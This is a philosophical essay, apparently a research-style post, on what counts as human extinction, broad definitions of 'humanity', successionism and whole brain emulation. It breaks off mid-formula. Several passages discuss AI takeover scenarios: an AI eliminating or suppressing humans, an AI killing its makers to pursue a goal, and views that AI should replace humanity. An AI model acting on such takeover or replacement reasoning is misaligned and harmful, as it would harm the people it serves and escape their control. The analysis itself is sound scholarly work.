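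This account also leaves open whether a future in which only unconscious AI remains would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves points out in a footnote that a takeover by non-sentient AI, together with human extinction, need not be one if the AI goes on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. The AI would then have no value of its own and would matter only as a means of creating those beings. If it created no one, the future would naturally count as a catastrophe, because nobody would be left to benefit. Relative to consciousness, there would be normative extinction until the AI created a conscious being.

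The benchmark assumes that immediate extinction would be very bad, as Greaves acknowledges. Some philosophers deny this, perhaps because they give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, or think that humans do so much harm to other animals that the world would be better without us. If they are right, the formula can count improvements as catastrophes. For example, if painless extinction would improve the future by 10, then v − x is −10. With α at one half, an event qualifies whenever v − c is greater than −5, so an event that made the future *better* by 2 would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves says that anyone who holds such a view would need a different benchmark, and leaves open what it should be. The concept would still be useful to them, since they could consider a permanent dictatorship a catastrophe even if they would not mind our species quietly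 coming to an end.

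## Can humanity outlive Homo sapiens?

Minimal, terminal and final extinction are different ways for *Homo sapiens* to end. We can also keep one type of extinction and vary what counts as humanity. Let H(t) be the number of members of humanity alive at time t. On the minimal definition, humanity is extinct once H(t) has fallen to zero. A *narrow* definition of humanity includes only *Homo sapiens*, so H(t) equals N(t) and humanity goes extinct in all six futures. A *broad* definition also includes later beings that meet some condition, so humanity may outlive our species, perhaps by billions of years.

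### Three broad definitions

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", not as the biological species. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, he denies that the biological concept of a species corresponds to what we have reason to value. Our descendants might change so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, and would then no longer be *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom thinks this need not be a catastrophe and might even be very desirable, depending on what they had become.

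Ord's condition for counting as humanity is moral agency, the ability to act on moral reasons. In *The Precipice* (2020), he says he focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of who can examine the world, respond to moral argument and choose what is best. If we disappeared, nothing would be left to push the world towards justice, unless we had given rise to other moral agents who could do so. Ord therefore includes any such agents in "humanity". *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that he wants to protect our potential, or our descendants' potential, to bring about whatever turns out to have value, which may include the welfare of other creatures. An ocean full of contented whales would contain some of that value but not humanity in Ord's sense, assuming that whales do not respond to moral argument.

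A third condition is moral status. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the view that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of ours, biological or not, with "at least comparable moral status". They want to estimate how many lives the future may hold, and they think a conscious digital being could matter as much as we do.

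This choice greatly affects the estimate. In the scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill take from Newberry's work, including digital life raises the number of future lives from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸ if civilisation stays on Earth, and from 10³⁶ to 10⁴⁵ if it spreads across the Milky Way. If "human" meant *Homo sapiens*, almost none of the lives in the totals that include digital life would be human, and preventing our extinction would help to secure them only to the extent that we were needed to create them.

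All three definitions include wise and kind uploads, but they differ on stranger beings. Suppose the only minds left are digital ones that listen to music in perfect bliss and never wonder what they ought to do. If they count as our descendants and have moral status comparable to ours, Greaves and MacAskill would have to call them human. Ord would not. The unconscious AI of the fifth future is intelligent and comes from Earth, so it belongs to humanity in Bostrom's sense if a machine can count as life. It lacks moral status if moral status requires consciousness. Whether it could be a moral agent depends on whether something without experiences can act for moral reasons.

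They also differ on descent. Suppose humans die out and, thirty million years later, crows evolve into a civilised species. The crows would be intelligent life from Earth, so on Bostrom's definition humanity would exist again, though he presumably did not intend this. We would not have given rise to them and they would not be our descendants, so on the other two definitions humanity would still be extinct. Greaves and MacAskill call the chances of humanity evolving again minuscule. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on Greaves's paper about existential catastrophe objects that this seems to overlook other species, at least if "humanity" includes any intelligent, conscious species that originates on Earth. Descent does not matter to that paper's argument, which requires only that whoever replaces us be intelligent and sentient.

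### When living humans are not enough

Broad definitions allow humanity to continue without any humans. Finneron-Burns argues that humans could also continue without humanity.

Finneron-Burns starts from the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings taken together, and observes that philosophers often seem to mean something more. Johann Frick, who argues that humanity's survival is valuable for its own sake, imagines successive generations that never learn that earlier ones existed, so each has to start from scratch. The species survives in this scenario, he says, but much of what we mean by "humanity" does not. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest. Someone who values the Great Sphinx can want it to last without wanting more Sphinxes. Someone who values a forest need not want more forests either, but does have to want new trees, because the old ones die. In the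 same way, humanity lasts only if new people keep replacing the old.

Three cases are meant to show that the survival of some humans is not enough. In *Last Man Standing*, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman. They can feed themselves and have children, but the population will never recover. A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, would think this better than extinction if the survivors' lives were worth living. Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would ask what the point was. People who work to prevent extinction would hardly be satisfied if only a few happy people survived.

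In the thought experiment *The Stupid Virus*, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. The victims still belong to *Homo sapiens*, but they have no complex language and create no art or science. The philosopher Derek Parfit described people who think extinction would be very bad mainly because it would cut short the sciences, the arts and moral progress. Finneron-Burns says such people should not prefer the virus to extinction, since either would destroy what matters to them.

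In *Hell on Earth*, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. She suspects that most people would not think humanity had survived.

If humanity has ended in all three cases, it must consist at least partly of what humans can do and how well they live. But if we define humanity only by reason, culture and flourishing, it could continue without us. Finneron-Burns tests this definition by imagining that everyone uploads their minds, or that AI becomes conscious. The resulting machines make scientific discoveries, have a culture and feel emotions. They might live longer than we do, feel no physical pain and have more time for games. By this definition, humanity would be doing very well.

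She rejects that verdict and suspects that many others would too, because they want human bodies to do the thinking and enjoy the flourishing. She therefore defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing" and concludes that it goes extinct in all four cases. She grants that anyone who includes bodies must explain why they matter. Her explanation, which she takes from Bernard Williams, is that it may matter to us that our own kind does these things, even if it doesn't matter from the point of view of the cosmos.

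### Losing value and ceasing to exist

The trouble with this argument is that things often lose their value without ceasing to exist. A German banknote from 1920 bought almost nothing by the end of 1923, but it was still a banknote. Similarly, we may agree that nothing we valued about humanity is left in these cases and still doubt that humanity has ended.

*Hell on Earth* is the least convincing of these cases. Finneron-Burns asks whether flourishing is part of what Frick means by humanity or only gives humanity its value. Her definition requires the first reading, but we would react to the case in the same way if the second were correct. Frick's words, as she quotes them, fit the second reading better. He wants humanity to flourish and not merely to survive while it "grimly soldiers on", which implies that humanity can exist without flourishing.

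Her definition also has odd consequences. Suppose the totalitarian government falls after twenty years and people rebuild good lives. Her definition implies that humanity went extinct and then came back, although most of these people had been alive the whole time. A government that made everyone on Earth miserable would also clearly be committing crimes against humanity, yet her definition implies that once everyone was miserable, there was no longer any humanity for it to wrong.

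*The Stupid Virus* is a better case, because reason is more plausibly part of what humanity is than happiness is. The definition concerns humanity as a whole, so an individual who cannot reason can still count as human. But if the virus wore off after a year, it would be more natural to say that humanity had recovered than that it had returned from extinction. Anyone who would call humanity extinct only if the damage were permanent is relying on permanence as well as the loss of reason.

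The survivors in *Last Man Standing* are close to functional extinction, which is enough to explain why their survival is so little comfort. Finneron-Burns criticizes the dictionary definition because it is hard to say how many people it takes to make up humanity. But her own definition requires thresholds for culture and flourishing, which look no easier to set.

The idea of existential catastrophe accounts for our reactions to all three cases without any claim about what humanity is. In each case the future loses most of its expected value, so each would probably count as an existential catastrophe on Greaves's formula, even though N(t) stays above zero. Even Bostrom counts the survival of a small, miserable population as an existential catastrophe, and Finneron-Burns correctly infers from this that the mere presence of *Homo sapiens* is not what matters. But Bostrom can call this outcome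 an existential catastrophe and still accept that the miserable population is what remains of humanity.

Her argument about uploads has a similar gap. She writes that, on her account, it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. This does not follow from her definition. If the uploads enjoy their lives, that is good for them, whatever we call them. Most people would think a planet of contented elephants better than a dead one, even though elephants are not humanity. She needs the further premise that only humanity can make the future worth having. Williams's idea of kinship might give us a reason to prefer humans to uploads, but not a reason to be indifferent between uploads and nothing.

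A defender could reply that she never meant to separate the two questions. She wants a definition that reflects what we value about humans, and ordinary speech gives her some support, since "humanity" also means decency and fellow feeling. A word with values built into it is fine if the people who use it share those values, but people who discuss the distant future generally don't.

### Why we want humanity to survive

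For this reason, one might let the meaning of "human" depend on what a person hopes will survive. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a future with billions of emulated minds and no human organisms. These minds descend from scans of people and still have psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours. He suggests that they may be human in some meaningful sense, and that many of us would value their world very differently from human extinction as we usually imagine it. If so, it may be a mistake to ask whether a biological group survives at all.

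He gives two examples of how our ethical commitments could instead settle whom to count as human. First, some people want to prevent extinction in order to conserve valuable things that already exist, and they will naturally count beings as human if their minds and bodies are similar enough to ours. The emulated people just described have a good chance of qualifying, while radically alien beings would not, even if they descended from us.

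Others care about which values will govern the future. Our present values are no doubt mistaken in some ways, but Mogensen suggests that working from them may offer the best chance of a morally good future, since the alternatives are indifferent nature or the values of whatever species takes over. On this view, it does not matter how alien our descendants become, provided they change for the right reasons. For example, two populations might both stop caring about privacy, one after centuries of argument and for reasons we would accept if we heard them, the other because a company altered everyone's brains to make them easier to advertise to. Even if the two ended up with the same psychology, only the first would clearly be human in the relevant sense.

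Mogensen's proposal explains why the argument over definitions is so hard to settle, because someone who wants to conserve existing people's ways of thinking and living and someone who wants good values to prevail are describing different things. The drawback is that they cannot discuss whether human extinction would be bad until each finds out which beings the other has in mind. A definition that covers only the beings whose survival we care about also makes extinction a loss almost automatically.

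He also points out that the choice matters less for dates close to the present. He asks how valuable the future would be if humanity survived until some date B. If B is near enough, the extinctions of humanity and *Homo sapiens* will probably coincide, because no unusual successors will have had time to appear. This helps when the danger is an asteroid next year, but it is less helpful to someone who sets B at 2100 and expects people to start uploading in 2080.

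If digital minds matter, we can count their welfare in full without calling them human. Mogensen frames his question around human survival, but still says that every being with moral status contributes to the value of the future. The worry that a narrow definition of humanity would leave digital minds out is therefore a weaker reason for adopting a broad one than it seems.

### Two ways to make room for successors

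Human extinction can be defined in two ways so that a future with worthy successors does not count. One is to widen "humanity" to include those successors and keep the minimal definition of extinction. The other is to keep "humanity" as *Homo sapiens* but also require that no successors take our place, which gives the definition called final extinction.

The table shows whether extinction occurs in each future under the three broad definitions, the definition that requires human bodies, and the definition of final extinction. The entries assume that our descendants, the uploads and the conscious AI are as intelligent, as morally capable and as well off as flourishing humans, that AI we build counts as our descendant, and that moral status requires consciousness. In the last column, a successor is a descendant with moral status comparable to ours. Torres's own usage is less strict and would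 give a different entry for unconscious AI. The machines in the last future are no more intelligent than a washing machine, because more intelligent machines might count as part of humanity.

| Future | Earth-originating intelligent life | Humans and new moral agents | Humans and descendants of comparable moral status | Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Final extinction of *Homo sapiens* |
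|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Births stop and nothing follows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Descendants become another species | No | No | No | Depends on whether their bodies count as human | No |
| 3. Everyone uploads | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4. Conscious AI remains | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| 5. Only unconscious AI remains | No, if machines can count as life | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
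| 6. Humans die out and return | Yes, for a thousand years | Yes, for a thousand years | Yes, for a thousand years | Yes, for a thousand years | No |

The column for descendants of comparable moral status matches the column for final extinction in every future except the last. This is no accident. If S(t) is the number of successors alive at time t, and the same condition decides who counts as a successor and who belongs to broad humanity, then

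H(t) = N(t) + S(t).

Neither number on the right can be negative, so H(t) is zero exactly when there are no *Homo sapiens* and no successors. If that remains true forever, broad humanity has gone for good and *Homo sapiens* has undergone final extinction. The two approaches disagree about the last future only because final extinction, unlike minimal extinction, has to be permanent, and they would never disagree if we required permanence in both.

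The two definitions still differ in how much they let us report. If we know only that H(t) is ten billion, we cannot tell whether there are ten billion of us, ten billion uploads or some mixture. Keeping N(t) and S(t) separate lets us say that *Homo sapiens* is extinct and that its successors are alive. People who prefer the broad definition can add that *Homo sapiens* has died out, but they are then using the narrow concept, which they can no longer call "human extinction".

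This has already caused some confusion. Greaves and MacAskill discuss asteroids and pandemics under the heading of human extinction, but they discuss takeover by a superintelligent AI in a separate section, on futures without extinction. Their reason is that a takeover need not reduce the number of future beings, since the AI might build a vast workforce of other AIs, whose welfare would matter. Yet they say in the same section that such an AI would have an incentive to "eliminate or permanently suppress human beings", where "human beings" must have its ordinary meaning, despite the footnote. They do want to prevent AI catastrophes as bad as extinction or worse. But someone who read only their discussion of extinction would not learn that an AI takeover might leave no humans alive.

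The broad definition also has an advantage. Uploads who remembered their childhoods and still followed football might well think of themselves as human, and they would have some reason to resent being described as the successors of an extinct humanity.

### Who is against human extinction?

Torres thinks the ambiguity matters in practice because it can hide opposite aims among people who all want to avoid human extinction. Suppose Anna and Ben both sign a petition against human extinction. Anna wants *Homo sapiens* to survive. Ben defines humanity broadly, and works for a company that hopes to build digital beings who will replace *Homo sapiens* within a century. Both are sincere, but each would be appalled if the other succeeded.

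A single work can contain this ambiguity. In the IEET essay about *Gedanken experimentus*, Torres distinguished risks to "Earth-originating intelligent life" from risks to our species, and found both ideas in Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which also refers to danger to humankind as a whole. Torres has since pointed out that the two ideas can differ greatly. If a superintelligent AI killed every member of our species, Earth-originating intelligent life would still exist, so on Bostrom's definition humanity would not be extinct, and the killing would be more like genocide than omnicide, the murder of everyone.

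Torres also makes the more serious charge that many transhumanists and longtermists are pro-extinctionists. *Pro-extinctionism* is the view that it would be better for us not to exist than to go on existing. People usually associate it with pessimists who think life is not worth living, or with environmentalists who think the rest of nature would be better off without us. Torres argues that it also fits those who campaign against "human extinction" but would welcome posthumans who supplanted *Homo sapiens*, or would not much mind what then became of us. Finneron-Burns concludes more mildly that Bostrom, Ord and others who would accept replacement do not seem concerned about humans at all, as opposed to what humans have achieved or could achieve.

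The point about ambiguity is clearly right. The charge of pro-extinctionism is harder to sustain against everyone who uses a broad definition, because people can use a definition that allows for replacement without recommending replacement. Bostrom says only that a change of species need not be a catastrophe and might be desirable. Ord wants new moral agents to count as part of humanity if we give rise to them, which is compatible with hoping that they live alongside us for as long as possible. The charge of concealment is not quite fair to Greaves and MacAskill, who state their definition openly, although few people who hear a slogan about preventing extinction will look for a definition in a footnote. The charge of pro-extinctionism does fit Derek Shiller, who openly concludes that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial beings with better lives.

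People who favour broad definitions could, in turn, accuse their opponents of supporting extinction. *Homo sapiens* will die out eventually. If successors could carry on the things that matter, then preventing any successor from ever existing guarantees that humanity, in the broad sense, will end when our species does. Each side's accusation is therefore correct under its own definition of extinction.

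Vilaça (2026) also criticizes Torres's reasoning in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, a reply to an article by Torres on superintelligence and extinction in the *Canadian Journal of Bioethics*. Vilaça agrees that human extinction is a relevant topic, but says that Torres's reasoning needs correcting at several points, and lists "bundle of fallacies" among the paper's keywords. Even if some of Torres's arguments are fallacious, Anna and Ben still disagree about what they have signed.

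Bostrom himself gives the most important reply, that the biological concept of a species does not match what we have reason to value. If he is right, Anna's attachment to *Homo sapiens* seems to rest on a mistake about what she really cares about. He is persuasive about gradual change, since it is hard to see why the ability to interbreed with twenty-first-century people should matter so much. But his own definition has the same problem. An AI that killed us all and filled the planet with paperclips would meet it, since the AI would be intelligent and come from Earth, even though hardly anyone would value that outcome.

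Bostrom could answer that a future full of paperclips would still be an existential catastrophe, because it would ruin the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. That is a good answer, but it uses the concept of existential catastrophe to judge whether a future is valuable, so the definition of "humanity" doesn't have to. It is then no objection to the narrow definition that the boundaries of *Homo sapiens* don't match what is valuable either.

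Ben presumably wants any beings that replace us to carry on from us, which the paperclip-maker would not do, even though it is intelligent and comes from Earth. To explain the difference, he has to say what relation such beings would need to have to us, however he defines human extinction.

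## What makes a later being our successor?

Final extinction requires that no successors take our place, so applying the definition requires deciding what a successor is. Coming after us is not enough. Suppose humans die out, and ten thousand years later aliens settle in what remains of our cities and get the dams working again. They literally take our place, but their only connection to us is that they live where we lived and use what we built. If civilised crows evolved on Earth thirty million years after our extinction, they would not be our successors either, because almost their only connection to us would be coming from the same planet.

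The aliens and the crows lack some relation to us that would make them our successors, and there are at least four candidates for that relation. A successor might have to descend from us, resemble us, have a moral status comparable to ours, or come about through changes we could endorse. These tests can also be combined. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, require both descent and comparable moral status.

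### Descent

A being passes the descent test if humans produced it directly, or produced something that then produced it. The aliens and the crows rightly fail this test.

"Produced" covers very different processes. A child ordinarily gets her DNA from two parents, and usually a language and an upbringing from whoever raises her. If a clinic edits a few dozen genes in the embryo, she still gets nearly all her DNA from her parents. If the clinic instead builds her whole genome from sequences in a database, she has no genetic parents in the usual sense, although people still made her.

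An upload gets no DNA from anyone, but it inherits one person's memories and temperament in far more detail than any child does. Uploading is still a poor substitute for having children because, if it works, it continues someone who already exists and adds nobody new. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) includes a researcher's account of a Silicon Valley dinner party where the host treated it as a replacement. He told his guests that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, since people could upload their consciousness instead.

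To train an AI on human writing, engineers start with a network of random numbers and repeatedly adjust them until the network predicts the next word well in an enormous collection of text. Millions of writers influence the resulting AI, but it is not a copy of any of them, and it learns nothing directly from the parts of human life that nobody wrote down.

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be our offspring. Our remote ancestors inherited almost everything through their genes, but humans also inherit culture, which we store in our nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still needs people to keep it going, but machines do more of this work every year. Once they can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will be able to pass between generations of machines without us. Moravec calls this a genetic takeover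 and describes a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Even if he is right that the machines would be our offspring, they could still usurp us and treat us badly.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette, the economist Robin Hanson says that AIs are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" for whatever in a person codes for their behaviour and that of their descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that AIs will carry our genes because we are now giving them tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and they will tend to pass these tendencies on to the AIs they help to build. Hanson concludes that anyone who instinctively wants to fight AIs because they are strange is making an evolutionary mistake,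 since natural selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants.

Some people objected that AIs are descendants only in a metaphorical sense. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson answers that the word is a technical term in the general theory of selection. It applies to later things that resemble an earlier thing because it caused them, and that tend to cause similar things in turn. He accepts that if you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are your descendants, as are the novels that your novel inspires. But the pebbles are not very valuable descendants, because they share few of your features and soon stop moving.

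This definition is much too broad for extinction, though it may suit a theory of selection. Under it, an avalanche that we set off would count as our descendant until it stopped. Hanson also uses criteria other than descent. He says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, are likely to spread widely, and "least hurt other descendants". An AI that killed every human would do very badly on the last criterion.

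A more basic objection, from a reader's comment under the post, is that many people care about having biological descendants because of instinct and tradition, and calling AIs "descendants" does not make people care about AIs in the same way. This seems right. Natural selection favours people who have more children, but that does not show that the many people who use contraception are making a mistake.

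Causing something to exist isn't enough to make anyone its parent either. An embryologist who injects a sperm into an egg causes a child to exist, but the child's parents are other people. Suppose we carelessly let a space probe carry bacteria to a distant moon, where they evolve into a civilisation over two billion years. We would have caused that civilisation to exist, but it would be no more our offspring than the crows would.

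Parenthood seems to require more, such as passing on one's own features or taking responsibility for the child. Moravec's machines meet both conditions to some degree. They inherit our culture, and he compares the simple machines of his day to newborns that need "parental care". By this standard, the engineers who train an AI have some claim to be its parents. The rest of us, who only wrote the text it was trained on, are more like unwitting sperm donors, because we contributed material without knowing it and took no responsibility for the result.

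### Resemblance

A being passes the resemblance test if its mind and body are sufficiently like ours. This is a natural test for the people Mogensen describes who want to conserve valuable things that already exist.

Finneron-Burns seems to apply a strict version of the resemblance test when she requires human bodies. But she requires them because of the kinship we feel with our own kind, and kinship is not the same as resemblance. A man who looks and talks exactly like your late brother is still a stranger. Similarly, if the aliens who settled the empty Earth happened to have bodies and minds just like ours, they would pass the resemblance test but have no more connection with us than any other aliens would.

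Slow change is also a problem for the test. Suppose we could measure how much two generations differ, and a generation passes only if it differs from us by no more than k. If each generation differs from the one before by a small amount e, generation n may differ from us by as much as n × e. With k = 10 and e = 0.1, generation 101 could be the first to fail, even though it differs from generation 100 no more than generation 100 differs from generation 99. If we instead compared each generation only with the one before, every generation would pass, including the last in a line that had slowly lost the ability to reason.

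Anyone who uses this test also has to say which resemblances matter. In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça hold that humans have intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should try to prevent our extinction. In case climate change or an incurable virus wipes us out anyway, they suggest creating humanoid robots that would learn our salient characteristics by imitation and so preserve and pass on our value. They expect it to be difficult to select the characteristics that successors would need to thrive, and they suggest leaving the choice to an algorithm, which they think could be preferable to more traditional ways of deciding.

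Robots that learned by imitating us would pick up our jealousy and spite along with our kindness. An algorithm could leave out the bad traits only if it had some standard for telling them from good ones. That standard would have to come from its designers or from the data they gave it, so somebody would still have decided which parts of humanity to keep.

### Moral status

A being passes the third test if its moral status is at least comparable to ours. In *Martin Rees*, an episode of the podcast The Trajectory, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella sums up the cosmologist Rees's view of AIs as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Rees's condition is close to this test, since many people think moral status comes from consciousness.

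By this test alone, both the aliens and the crows would count as our successors. So would aliens who never left their own galaxy, unless we add that successors have to live where we used to. Without that condition, if a civilisation like ours existed elsewhere in the universe, nothing that happened on Earth could cause our final extinction while that civilisation lasted.

The word "comparable" is also a problem. Mogensen notes that, on one popular view, moral status does not come in degrees, and a mouse's pain matters as much as a human's if it is equally intense and lasts as long. On this view, mice have the same moral status as we do. Mice will probably outlive us, so they would count as our successors if comparable moral status were enough. Greaves and MacAskill avoid this result because they also require descent.

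It is also unclear which machines would qualify. According to Mogensen, many philosophers think a being has moral status if and only if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Some think consciousness is enough even without such feelings, and others that preferences might be enough without consciousness. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on Lavazza and Vilaça's article, Alexandre Erler observes that they seem to allow for successors with no subjective experience. He doubts that such successors would preserve much of value. He thinks few of us would want to live extra years as unconscious sleepwalkers, even if we became superb at chess or finished a novel that nobody would ever consciously read.

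Nina Panickssery's 2025 post *Why I am not a successionist* describes a case in which the newcomers clearly have moral status. Chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. Panickssery objects to AI replacing us because it would be more like the llamas' takeover than our own ancestors' gradual evolution into us. The llamas may pass a loose version of the descent test, if the chimps bred them. But the chimps never agreed to any of this, and nothing in the story suggests they would have.

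### Changes we could endorse

The fourth test concerns how the later beings came about. It builds on Mogensen's suggestion that our descendants may change as much as they like if they "become alien for the right reasons". He proposes judging this by whether the transitions from us to them, especially the changes in values, are *ratifiable*, meaning that someone could rightly approve them, whether or not anyone ever votes on them. He leaves open who that someone would be.

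People alive today are the obvious candidates to ratify future changes, but by Mogensen's account many of our values are badly mistaken. A slave trader in 1750 would have refused to ratify a future without slavery. We could let each generation ratify the next change, but this brings back the problem of small steps. Each of a hundred generations might give up a little independence for comfort, until the last were the contented pets of their machines, an outcome the first generation would never have accepted. Asking the beings who result from these changes is even worse, because anyone who can rewrite minds can also make them grateful for it.

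The best test is probably whether present people would accept the later being if they knew all the facts, had heard the arguments and were free from manipulation. This would fit Mogensen's word "ratifiable". But people disagree about what counts as reasoning well, and of two thoughtful, well-informed people, one might still accept a future without *Homo sapiens* and the other reject it.

In practice, a small group may make the decision for everyone. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". But a few companies would do the designing, and the article predicts that their owners would never let most people join them in the new digital form. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* imagines people who admire their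 own AI's compassion and intelligence so much that they choose it as their descendant. They may be entitled to do that, but they would be endorsing the change only for themselves, and other people might want human descendants.

The endorsement test can also be too strict. Suppose our distant descendants lose all interest in music through a genetic accident. They do not lose it for any reason, good or bad, so it is doubtful that the change is ratifiable. But a daughter who grows up with values her parents abhor is still their daughter, and it would likewise be odd to deny that these descendants are our successors.

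### Worthy successors

Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor" is a bolder version of the endorsement test. According to a Wired article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the goal of advanced AI should be a mind so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer" to let it, rather than humanity, decide the future course of life. This definition makes "you" the judge but does not settle what happens when people disagree.

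Faggella's criteria are clearer in a talk he gave in New York in September 2025, which Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He asked whether we should let AI take over if it could spread the flame much further and create kinds of bliss and moral value that we cannot imagine. A worthy successor would therefore have to be conscious and better than we are at spreading and enriching conscious life, but it would not have to resemble us.

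Vox's reporter objects that a thing is always valuable *to* someone, and that "we’re valuable to us". This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims to judge from the point of view of the cosmos, although conscious AIs could presumably say the same about themselves.

*A case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* raises a more practical worry. It describes "Ants 2.0", which are about as intelligent as pigeons but have no instinct to dig nests, leave trails to food or look after their young. If they replaced ordinary ants, they would soon die out, leaving no ants of either kind. An AI might likewise surpass us in intelligence but lack whatever has kept our species going. If we handed the world over to such an AI and it failed, final extinction would come soon after our own. Faggella can answer that a successor which died out so quickly would not be worthy, but it may be hard to tell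 in advance which successors would last.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people who build AI might find the idea attractive because they feel a tension between their work and its dangers, which gives them a motive to accept stories in which they are heroes and the future will be good. Faggella could still be right, since people can have self-serving motives for believing something true, but this motive is a reason not to let AI developers approve the change for everyone else.

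Faggella's definition also doesn't specify whether the predecessor dies out. It is about who *determines the future*, and a ruler who abdicates can live on under a successor. *Against Against Handover* distinguishes people who want AIs to take over even if they kill humans or override their interests from people who think humans might be better off with trustworthy AIs in charge. If the second group succeeded, AIs would replace us in power while *Homo sapiens* survived. In an interview on The Trajectory, Joe Carlsmith moves further from the idea of replacement, describing a worthy successor as a wiser civilisation that AI would help us become.

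### The tests compared

The table applies each test to seven cases. It assumes that moral status requires consciousness and that the aliens and the crows are conscious.

| Case | Descent | Resemblance | Comparable moral status | Endorsable transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants who slowly become another species | Yes | Less and less | Yes | Depends on why they changed |
| Uploads of everyone | Yes | In mind, not in body | Only if conscious | Yes, if everyone freely agreed |
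| Conscious AI to which the last humans gladly leave the Earth | Yes | Partly, in mind | Yes | Yes, if they were free and well informed |
| Unconscious AI that outlives us after a plague | Yes | Only in what it can do | No | Probably not |
| AI that kills its makers | Yes | Partly, in what it can do | Only if conscious | No |
| Aliens who settle the empty Earth | No | Only by coincidence | Yes | No, since nothing leads from us to them |
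| Crows that become civilised | No | Partly, in mind | Yes | No, since nothing leads from us to them |

An AI that kills its makers is the most important case for the definition of final extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that such an AI might be a reasonably satisfactory successor, depending on its characteristics. Erler thinks this is unlikely. In the usual scenarios, the AI is an unconscious tool that pursues a goal we gave it in a way we did not foresee, for example by infecting everyone with cancer to find a cure as fast as possible.

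An AI that killed us all would pass the descent test, because we built it. If the "no successors" clause in the definition of final extinction counts any descendant as a successor, humanity would not have undergone final extinction, even if the AI felt nothing and ran drug trials forever in an empty hospital. Requiring moral status as well would exclude that AI, but not a conscious one that killed us just as ruthlessly. The endorsement test would exclude both, since none of the people they killed would have endorsed the change.

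The law has also had to separate descent from succession. In 1889 New York's highest court refused to let Elmer Palmer inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned, though nobody denied that he was the man's grandson. But the court had to deal only with the killer himself, not his descendants. If an AI killed us all, the machines descended from it ten thousand years later might be conscious, gentle and ashamed of what it had done. Under the endorsement test they could still never become our successors, whatever they did, because the transition that led to them would include the killing.

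## If everyone were uploaded, would anyone have survived?

Uploads seem like good candidates for successors, at least if everyone freely agreed to upload. But most people who agreed would do so because they expected to wake up afterwards. If they were right, the uploads would hardly be successors, since they would be the same people in a new form. If they were wrong, uploading would have killed billions of people.

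A person would survive uploading only if the upload were conscious and were the same person as the one who went in. An upload could be conscious without being the same person. If an exact duplicate of you took over your job and your marriage after your death, it might be conscious, but most people would say that you were still dead.

### How uploading would work

Uploading depends on *whole brain emulation*, the attempt to build a computer model that works the way a particular brain does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Researchers record the activity of an animal's neurons while it is alive. After it dies, they preserve its brain chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.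 The result is a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers then write rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs, adjust the rules to fit the recordings, and connect the model to a simulated or robotic body.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which gives the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which also gives them for the same internal reasons. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if you ask about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

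Only the emulation has any claim to be a widow's husband, because only it carries on his mental states, even though she might find the two equally convincing for an evening. The "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford University announced in November 2026 would not be an upload of anyone either, because it would be based on scans that cannot pick out single neurons. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people.

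### How far emulation has come

The most advanced work is on fruit flies. In September 2026 researchers published a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026) call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons in *A connectomics milestone*.

A map doesn't do anything until someone adds rules. In a model of the female fly's brain from 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues had each neuron add up its inputs and fire on reaching a threshold. They gave all the neurons the same threshold and timing. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how they set the strength of the connections. Let Aᵢⱼ be the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if j inhibits i. The strength of the connection is then

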